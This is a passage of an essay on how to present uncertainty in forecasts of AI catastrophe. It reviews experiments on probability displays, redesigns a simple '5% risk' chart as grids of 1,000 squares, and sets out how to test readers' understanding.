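Everyone saw a temperature forecast. Some also saw the chance of freezing, and others saw a computer's recommendation based on the 17% rule. These are the results for students who started with the more accurate of two sets of forecasts:

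| Added to the temperature forecast | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average daily loss compared with the best choices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.14 | $330 |
| A recommendation | 2.21 | $293 |
| Chance of freezing, as a percentage | 2.58 | $223 |
| Chance of freezing, as days out of 100 | 2.82 | $205 |

The recommendation made no clear difference, although students who always followed it would have made the best choice every day. The students apparently wanted to know the reason for it.

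When the forecasts became less accurate, students who could see the probabilities made better decisions than those who couldn't. Fan charts similarly softened the reaction to a bad inflation forecast. But the probabilities had no clear benefit for students who had started with the less accurate forecasts, even after the forecasts improved. Adding a range may not help a forecaster regain lost trust.

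The percentages also made students less cautious on some nights when caution was the better choice. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw it as a percentage left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw it as "days out of 100" and 51% for those who saw only the temperature.

*Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* describes a study of tornado warnings in which maps coloured by probability increased fear and protective action where the chance of a tornado was above 60%. Below 40%, the maps had about the same effect as an ordinary warning area. LEAP's median forecasts of AI catastrophe are all 10% or lower, so an accurate display of them may cause less alarm than campaigners want.

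### Why the type of uncertainty matters

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found a clearer pattern after sorting 48 publications by the type of uncertainty people saw. The AI examples in this table are invented.

| Type of uncertainty | Example for AI | Effect on belief, credibility and willingness to act |
|---|---|---|
| A range or probability | "5%, with a range of 1% to 20%" | Positive or none |
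| A known gap in the evidence | "Nobody has tested these safeguards on superintelligence" | Mixed |
| Disagreement | "Some experts say 0.1% and others say 20%" | Often negative, never positive |
| A reminder that science changes | "New research may change this estimate" | Mixed, with few studies |

A "negative" effect in the review can simply mean that people believed a claim less, so the negative result for disagreement is not necessarily a reason to avoid charts that show divided forecasters. If experts really do disagree about a warning, a reader who becomes less sure of it has understood the chart.

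Scientific disagreement can also push people further apart. In an experiment included in the review, Nan and Daily found that reports of scientists disagreeing about vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents less supportive.

*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), a newer review of 43 articles, found less positive results for ranges. Presenting ranges and probabilities made attitudes slightly more negative, by 0.15 standard deviations. Presenting disagreement had a similar effect, at 0.12. Neither affected credibility.

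The two reviews probably conflict partly because Gustafson and Rice looked at whether each study found a significant effect, a method that can miss small effects. They recorded no negative effect for van der Bles and colleagues' ranges, although the combined analysis of those experiments found a small drop in trust in the numbers. Researchers also measure different things. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) counted 68 measures of uncertainty in 58 studies. On the present evidence, showing a range may slightly reduce trust in a forecaster, but not enough to justify leaving it out.

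### Two versions of the same election forecast

A designer who has decided to show uncertainty still has to choose how, and two accurate versions of a forecast can affect people differently. Election forecasters can report either the share of the vote they expect a candidate to get or the candidate's chance of winning. If the forecast for the vote share is a bell curve with average *m* and standard deviation *s*, both in percentage points, then in a two-candidate race

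P(win) = Φ((*m* − 50)/*s*),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. A candidate with an expected 55% of the vote and a standard deviation of 4.4 points has an 87% chance of winning.

In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an invented Senate race. Some saw a candidate's vote share, some saw the chance of winning, and others saw both. The participants then estimated both figures.

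| Forecast shown | Average estimate of vote share | Average estimate of the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the candidate's probability of winning expected a much bigger victory, even though they thought the candidate's chances were lower than the forecast probability. Some confused the probability with the vote share. Among people who saw only the probability, 8.6% gave a vote share within one percentage point of it. Showing the vote share as well cut this to 2.1%, but made people's estimates of the chance of winning less accurate.

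The two forecasts weren't quite equivalent for the half of the vote-share group who also saw a margin of error of two points. If that margin covered all the uncertainty, a candidate on 55% would have a more than 99.99% chance of winning, not 87%. The researchers had calculated the margin for the average of 20 simulated polls, but based the 87% on the much larger differences between individual polls. This mismatch probably had little effect on the results, because people gave similar answers with and without the margin.

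In a second experiment, 1,171 people played an election game for money. Voting cost $1, and each player gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Players saw both the vote share and the chance of winning before deciding whether to vote. Moving the chance of winning from 50% to 70% reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points, and moving it to 90% reduced voting by 6.9 points. Changes in the vote share had no detectable effect.

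The wider range of the probabilities may explain much of this difference, since they went up to 90% in the game while vote shares never went above 60%. Each extra point away from 50% reduced voting by an estimated 0.17 points for probabilities and 0.13 for vote shares, though the second estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. People seem to respond to the size of the number, and a small lead becomes a much larger number when it is shown as a probability.

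*Mundus vult decipi, ergo decipiatur* (Bauer, Klima and colleagues, 2021) recommends showing the probabilities of events instead of party shares, to stop polls from looking more accurate than they are. A format can explain a forecast well and still have an unwanted effect on behaviour.

AI forecasts can also be stated over different periods. If the yearly risk is constant, "10% within ten years" and "about 1% a year" describe the same forecast, but the first will probably worry people more, just as the 50-year figure in the seatbelt study made participants more cautious.

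### Why a wide range alarms some readers and reassures others

Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown odds. Suppose someone can draw a ball from one of two bags and wins a prize if it is red. The first bag holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer the first bag. They often still prefer it when the prize is for drawing black, so they can't simply believe that the second bag has fewer red balls. Kerr and colleagues suggest that this dislike may explain why vague caveats reduce trust more than ranges do.

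A reader who dislikes unknown odds may pay more attention to the top of a range. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe between 1% and 20%, and a reader gives the top of the range a weight of *w*. The reader then acts as if the risk were

20*w* + 1(1 − *w*) per cent.

If *w* is 0.7, this is 14.3%, and if *w* is 0.3, it is 6.7%. Suppose two readers with these values of *w* would each support an expensive safeguard only if the probability were at least 10%. The first would support it and the second would oppose it, although they saw the same range.

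Experiments in Gustafson and Rice's review show that uncertainty can increase concern. Johnson and Slovic found that giving a range for a chemical hazard made people see more risk and trust the source more, but also think the source was less expert. Han and colleagues found that uncertainty about a cancer risk increased worry without changing how large people thought the risk was. In Markon and Lemyre's study of tap water, admitting gaps in knowledge made people more willing to act.

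Uncertainty can also give people a reason, sometimes a good one, to carry on as they are. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a safeguard that removes the risk costs 5. A forecaster who puts the risk at 10% and expects no new evidence should buy the safeguard now, because doing nothing has an expected cost of 10 units.

Waiting is better for a forecaster whose 10% is the average of two equally likely risks, 1% and 19%, and who expects to find out which is right before any catastrophe could happen. If the risk turns out to be 19%, they can buy the safeguard for 5. If it turns out to be 1%, they can accept an expected loss of 1. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

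0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3,

compared with 5 for acting immediately.

Waiting stops being the better choice if the safeguard might come too late. Let *q* be the chance that it no longer works by the time the evidence arrives. The expected cost of waiting becomes

0.5 × (5(1 − *q*) + 19*q*) + 0.5 × 1 = 3 + 7*q*,

which is more than 5 when *q* is above 2/7, or about 29%. A wide range alone therefore doesn't tell readers whether to wait. They also need to know what evidence could narrow it, when that evidence might arrive and whether they could still act on it.

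### How a Harvard audience responded to a talk on AI risk

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments in the discussion that followed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's estimates changed.

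Of about 180 people who attended the event, 89 answered surveys both before and after it. They chose from seven ranges to estimate how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies continued largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from 40–60% to 60–80%. The researchers used the midpoints of these ranges to report a rise from 50% to 70%.

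The jump in the median overstates how much people changed their minds. The average rose by only about 6 percentage points, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. Newcomers to the subject changed their answers most.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
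| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from only two people. Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they had updated their beliefs rather than become confused. But a persuasive talk could make newcomers more confident whether or not its claims were true.

The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI killing everyone, and their median estimate was already 50% when they arrived. AI researchers gave a median of 5% in 2023 to a similar question that didn't assume companies would continue unimpeded. The event's survey had no control group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The results are reasonable evidence that a talk can change newcomers' answers within about an hour, but they provide very little evidence about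 diagrams because the event didn't compare different ways of showing a forecast.

### Whether a diagram should persuade

Some advocates would rather not show the uncertainty. If they are right that a catastrophe is likely and time is short, a chart that encourages people to wait could lead to deaths. Opponents can also exploit honest doubts. The National Academy of Sciences' *Communicating Uncertainty* (2018) gives the example of the tobacco industry, which argued that the health effects of smoking were uncertain. Osman and colleagues, quoted by van der Bles and colleagues, argue that the push for more openness about scientific uncertainty "does more harm than good".

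The road-salting experiment gives some support to the worry that showing uncertainty discourages action, since percentages made students less cautious when the probability was 17–23%. But removing the uncertainty doesn't reliably make people act either. LeClerc notes that officials warned of "certain death" when Hurricane Ike approached the US Gulf Coast in 2008, and 40% of residents still ignored orders to leave.

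People who think a diagram should only inform have a stronger case. Readers can accept a 5% forecast and still disagree about what to do, because they differ in how much risk they will tolerate and what they would give up to reduce it. A display designed to push them towards one decision takes that choice away. It would also persuade readers just as well if the forecast were badly wrong, and AI companies could use the same methods to make the risk look small.

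*Communicating the Value and Values of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that when communicators play down the limits of their evidence, the public finds it harder to understand why scientific advice changes. AI forecasters often revise their estimates, so readers who had seen only a confident figure could take each revision as proof of incompetence.

A designer can't avoid influencing readers, since even the choice between a yearly risk and a ten-year risk affects how alarming a forecast looks. The best choice is the version that fits the decision readers face. Someone deciding on a safeguard that will last ten years needs the ten-year risk, whichever side of the debate it helps. A person who thinks the forecast is far too high should still be able to agree that the diagram shows it fairly.

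Advocates can make their argument in the text beside the diagram, so that readers can accept the probability shown even if they reject the argument. For example, an advocate might write in the caption, "The median expert gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid," and then in the article, "We think this is high enough to justify compulsory safety testing."

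## Redrawing and testing an AI risk diagram

A designer could reduce that caption to a large red "5%" under the title "Risk of AI catastrophe". The number would be a real survey result, but readers would have to guess almost everything else about it.

### What the red 5% leaves out

The title doesn't define "catastrophe". A reader who counts 50 deaths as a catastrophe could underestimate the experts' concern by 57 percentage points, since their median probability for a disaster of that size by 2050 was 62%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters put the same event at 70% and the public put it at 35%.

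The deadline and the condition are missing too. LEAP's experts gave the same median, 5%, for a catastrophe by 2050 if AI progress is rapid and for a catastrophe by 2100 with no stated condition. Their overall figure for 2050 was 2%, so anyone who reads the red number as an overall forecast for 2050 will think the risk is two and a half times as high as the experts said.

The designer has also left out who made the estimate, when, on what basis and how much they disagreed. The red is a further problem because it can make the risk seem greater. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) cites research in which adding colour to a warning, particularly red, significantly increased how risky people thought something was.

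### A version to draw from

Two grids of 1,000 squares, one for each speed of AI progress, would fix most of these problems.

| Part | What to draw or print | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years" | Readers learn the event and deadline before they see a number |
| Line below the title | "Each square is a possible future for the whole world. Only one will happen." | Readers may otherwise take the squares for people |
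| Upper label | "If AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers: 10 in 1,000 (1%)" | The condition comes before the probability |
| Upper grid | 20 rows of 50 squares, with the first 10 squares of the top row dark blue and the rest white with a grey outline | The white squares keep the total in view |
| Lower label | "If AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks: 50 in 1,000 (5%)" | The wording matches the upper label, so the difference is easy to find |
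| Lower grid | The same size and colours, with the whole top row dark blue | Equal totals let readers compare the blue squares directly |
| Spread | Under each grid, one dot for each expert's answer, and the range that contains the middle half of the answers | A median alone hides disagreement |
| Basis | "Median personal judgments of experts surveyed in May and June 2026. Nothing comparable has happened, and nobody simulated these futures." | A neat grid can look like the output of a model |

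Each grid is about 15 centimetres wide and 6 centimetres tall, with squares 2 millimetres wide and gaps of 1 millimetre. The blue row in the lower grid is five times as long as the blue strip in the upper one, so readers can see the ratio without counting. A grid with 40 rows of 25 squares would be easier to read on a phone.

Grids of 100 squares could also show 1% and 5%, but with 1,000 squares the designer can describe the experts' individual answers in the same units. An answer of 0.3%, for example, is three squares in 1,000 but only 0.3 of a square in 100. Larger counts may make both risks seem greater, however, so the two sizes are worth testing against each other.

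The labels describe the two scenarios because "slow progress" could mislead readers. In the 2025 wording of LEAP's slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that this was already a lot of progress and that the panel had no scenario in which AI stagnated. Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the LEAP paper, replied that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. People who study AI disagree this much about what counts as slow, so a general reader can't be expected to guess what the word means.

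To draw the spread, the designer needs to get the individual answers from the institute and plot them on a logarithmic axis, with a separate column for zero. A note should explain that the published median may not be exactly the middle dot because of LEAP's weighting. Until the answers are available, the space should contain the sentence "The experts disagreed, but the published summary doesn't give the range of their answers."

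Showing every answer may also make the risk seem greater. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) describes an experiment with Covid-19 forecasts in which displays of six or more models raised people's estimates of the risk more than shaded gradients or confidence intervals did. The dots still show disagreement most accurately, but a test should check whether they also raise readers' estimates of the risk.

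Even the full version doesn't show how unsure each expert was, how likely either scenario is, or what the risk would be if progress fell between the two. Readers may average the two grids and conclude that the overall risk is 3%, so the designer should add, "With no assumption about AI progress, the experts' median was 2%."

With more room, the designer could mention one reason the forecasters' estimates differed. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into taking protective measures before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

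### Setting up a test

The simplest test would randomly assign readers to either the red 5% or the redesign. Random assignment matters because people who choose to read a detailed chart probably know more about the subject already. But this comparison would be too easy to win, since nobody can learn the deadline from a diagram that doesn't give one. A better test has four versions:

- the red 5%
- the full text of the redesign, without grids
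- the full text with grids of 1,000 squares
- the full text with grids of 100 squares

Comparing the full text with and without the grids shows whether they help. This needs testing because pictures in Savelli and Joslyn's temperature experiment caused a mistake that plain text prevented.

Readers should keep the diagram in front of them while they answer, unless the designer wants to test memory. Each question below should include the option "I can't tell from the diagram". For people who see the red 5%, that is the correct answer to the first three questions.

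| Topic | Question | Correct answer for the redesign | A mistake to include as an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | What would AI have to do? | Kill more than 10% of humanity within five years | Kill everyone |
| Deadline | By when would the catastrophe happen? | 2050 | 2030 |
| Condition | What does the 5% estimate assume? | AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030 | Nothing |
| Odds | Under that assumption, how likely is a catastrophe? | 5%, or 50 in 1,000 | 5% of people will die |

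The 2030 option is important because the redesign contains two dates, and a reader who confuses them will think the experts expect a catastrophe 20 years sooner than they do.

#### Asking what readers believe

A reader can understand the experts' estimate and still think it is wrong. The test therefore needs a separate question after the ones about the diagram, such as "What do *you* think the probability is?"

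A change in readers' estimates doesn't show whether the diagram is good. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans, who estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity. The median estimate was 11%. Each person then read one of 11 short texts, and the argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates. A commenter pointed out that it gave the experts' estimate as around 5%, below many people's initial estimates. The redesigned diagram could lower readers' estimates for the same reason, and this would be a sensible response.

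#### A decision with a right answer

Researchers can't pay participants according to whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2050, but participants can play a game with the same probabilities. In each round, a participant starts with 100 points, which convert to money, and learns which of the two AI scenarios applies. They can buy insurance for 3 points. A computer then picks one of 1,000 squares at random, and an uninsured participant loses all 100 points if the square is blue.

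Without insurance, the expected loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1 point in the scenario where AI is only an assistant, and 0.05 × 100 = 5 points in the scenario where it matches the best humans. Someone who wants as many points as possible should buy insurance only in the second scenario. Cautious people may buy it in both, so the useful result is how much choices differ between versions of the diagram. People who saw only the red 5% will probably buy it both times, which would show the harm of leaving out the condition.

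The squares may not improve people's choices. *Effects of icon arrays to communicate risk* (Price, Carlock and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which participants repeatedly decided whether to risk a 5–25% chance of losing a large number of points. Participants did no better with scattered or grouped icons than with percentages.

A task closer to real policy would ask people to divide money between several dangers. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) studied choices of this kind, in which the aim is to survive every danger. Suppose two independent dangers have probabilities of 20% and 60%, and there is enough money to cut one by 10 percentage points. Cutting the smaller one gives a survival chance of 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%, while cutting the larger one gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Someone could read both probabilities correctly and still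 choose badly because they didn't multiply, so the insurance game, which requires less reasoning, is a better test of a diagram.

#### How many readers to recruit

Suppose 60% of readers answer all four questions correctly with the full text alone, and the designer wants to detect an improvement to 70% with the grids. The usual standard is a 5% significance level, which limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. The number of readers needed for each version is

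*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *p̄* is their average. With 0.6 and 0.7, the result is (1.322 + 0.565)² / 0.01 ≈ 356.

| Improvement to detect | Readers per version |
|---|---|
| 60% to 80% | 82 |
| 60% to 70% | 356 |
| 60% to 65% | 1,471 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many readers. Four versions with 356 readers each need 1,424 readers in total, which is enough if the designer chooses one main comparison in advance. Testing all six pairs of versions makes a false positive more likely. Dividing the 5% significance level by six corrects for this, but raises the requirement to about 550 readers per version, or 2,200 in total.

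A smaller pilot should come first, to check that participants understand the questions. If a third of them misunderstand a question, a bigger sample will make the results more precise but won't correct the misunderstanding.

### How such tests can mislead

People's preferences are a poor guide to which diagram they read most accurately. In *Why Evaluating Uncertainty Visualization is Error Prone*, Hullman (2016) found that researchers had often collected ratings of ease, helpfulness or visual appeal, sometimes instead of measuring accuracy. People often prefer not to see uncertainty because it is complicated, so a preference test could easily favour the red 5%. Confidence is also a poor guide, because people can feel surer of an answer they reached by a mental shortcut.

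Researchers can't check whether readers' own estimates of the risk are correct. They can check an estimate about repeated events, such as bus arrivals, against how often those events happen. But AI will either cause a catastrophe by 2050 or not, and that single outcome wouldn't reveal whether 5% had been the right probability. Researchers can only score what readers understood from the diagram and check that their beliefs are consistent. Someone who gives a 30% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of no catastrophe has probably misunderstood the question.

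The way people enter an answer can change it. In the AI Impacts poll, people gave substantially lower estimates when they chose from buttons than when they used a slider or typed a number. The buttons included "<1%" and "1–5%", which may have made low answers seem more acceptable. People who used a slider also changed their answers more often after reading an argument, perhaps because it is hard to return a slider to exactly the same place.

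Changing the units can have a far larger effect, as the public's answers in percentages and odds suggested in the 2022 tournament. Hullman recommends asking for counts, such as "how many times out of 100?", because they reduce noise in people's answers. But a question about "squares out of 1,000" would favour readers who had seen 1,000 squares. Asking half of each group for a count and the other half for a percentage would show whether those readers had an advantage.

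Readers who assume that more powerful AI must be more dangerous could also guess correctly which scenario has the higher risk without looking at either grid. Hullman advises including cases that expose shortcuts like this, so a designer could show some people a practice diagram, clearly marked as invented, in which the assistant scenario has 50 blue squares and the more powerful AI has 10. Readers who still choose the more powerful AI as the riskier one are relying on their assumptions.

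Reviews of earlier studies don't offer a standard test to copy. *In Pursuit of Error* (Hullman, Qiao and colleagues, 2018) identified 372 different evaluation paths (routes from a test's purpose to its measurements and analysis) in 86 publications. Two studies may reach different conclusions about the best display because they measured different things.

#### Confusing a precise average with agreement

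The test needs separate questions about the spread under each grid, because readers may confuse a confidence interval, which shows uncertainty about an average, with a prediction interval, which shows where individual results are likely to fall. If individual results have a standard deviation of *s*, the average of *n* results has a standard error of *s*/√*n*. With results from 100 people, a 95% prediction interval is therefore about ten times as wide as a 95% confidence interval.

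In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020), people who saw confidence intervals overestimated a treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for it than people who saw prediction intervals. In a second experiment, widening the range of the axis reduced the error, but prediction intervals and animated outcomes worked better. Zhang, Heck and colleagues later found in three experiments that even experts confuse the two kinds of uncertainty these intervals show (*An illusion of predictability in scientific results*).

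Drawing a confidence interval around LEAP's 5% could make this mistake easy. With 300 equally weighted answers, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs roughly from the 44th to the 56th percentile of the answers. It would leave out nearly nine in ten answers, yet readers could think that almost all the experts agreed. The dots and the range for the middle half of the answers avoid this problem.

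A researcher could test whether readers understand the dots by taking the diagram away and asking them to place 20 markers where they think the experts' answers fell. Hullman describes a study by Goldstein and Rothschild in which people recalled a set of numbers more accurately when they built the whole distribution this way than when they answered questions about its median or extremes.

A mark for the median may draw attention away from the spread. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested four ways of showing uncertainty, each with and without a mark for the average. Adding the mark slightly biased people's estimates and decisions. The blue squares already show the median, so the designer could leave that mark off the row of dots.

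### Whether anyone has tested AI catastrophe diagrams

No published experiment appears to have tested how well readers understand diagrams of the probability of AI catastrophe. The closest study, *Atlas of AI Risks* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2025), is about facial recognition. Its interactive map shows 138 possible uses of the technology as dots and gives the risks, benefits and safeguards for each.

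The researchers first asked 40 Americans what such a tool should contain. Twenty-two of them preferred a guided story to a dashboard or a simulation, though participants worried that a story could introduce bias by dwelling on risks or benefits. Another 140 people then evaluated the Atlas against a map of the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported AI failures. They found the Atlas easier to use, preferred its appearance and thought it gave a more balanced view.

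These results are useful for anyone designing an interactive guide to AI. But the study focused on usability and appearance, and the Atlas doesn't show the odds of a global catastrophe, so we can't tell from the results whether readers would understand the two grids.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* randomly assigned people to read five headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate dangers or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance across three studies, so readers can check that they didn't choose their predictions after seeing the results. A test of AI risk diagrams could use the same design, with diagrams in place of headlines.

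### Judging someone else's diagram

Globaia's chart *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* has separate bands for surveys, individual estimates and people who expressed a view without a number. A dashed arrow marks an estimate that its author has revised, which helps avoid presenting an old view as current. But readers have to hover over a row to see the wording, date and source. This information disappears in a screenshot, and pop-ups barely helped in the experiment on probability words.

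Globaia also converts forecasts for 2100 into yearly risks so that readers can compare them with safety limits for other technologies. Spread over 75 years, the superforecasters' 0.38% becomes about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the AI experts' 3% becomes about 1 in 2,500. The chart gives the tolerated risk for an existing dam as 1 in 10,000 a year.

The arithmetic is right if the yearly risk is constant, but the comparison could reassure people too much. The superforecasters' figure is half the limit for a dam, even though extinction would kill far more people than a dam failure.

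Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* groups people by whether they think outside controls on AI would be enough, and marks those who build or fund the systems. This helps readers see the reasoning and interests behind a number. It includes a warning that the conditions, deadlines and definitions of "doom" vary, so readers should be cautious about comparing estimates directly. But direct comparison is still the easiest way to read the chart, because it has a single scale from 0% to 100%.

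It also helps to check whether a chart's source has since been corrected. Bouchard records that by December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had reworded its LEAP report so that it no longer called predicted vote shares probabilities. A chart made from the earlier text could still mislabel those shares as probabilities.

These questions will catch most of the problems in a diagram of AI risk:

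1. What exactly has to happen, how bad does it have to be, and by when?
2. Does the estimate assume anything, such as rapid progress or weak safeguards?
3. Who gave the number, when, and have they changed it since?
4. Does the label match the question the forecasters answered?
5. Does any band or row of dots show one person's uncertainty, disagreement between people, or the precision of an average?
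6. Can readers see the chance that the event doesn't happen?
7. Do all the estimates on the same scale refer to the same event, deadline and condition?
8. Would the colours, axis or comparisons make the same number look much larger or smaller if the designer changed them?
9. Does the diagram explain whether the number comes from data, a model or personal judgment?
10. Has anyone checked that readers understand it, rather than only asking whether they like it?
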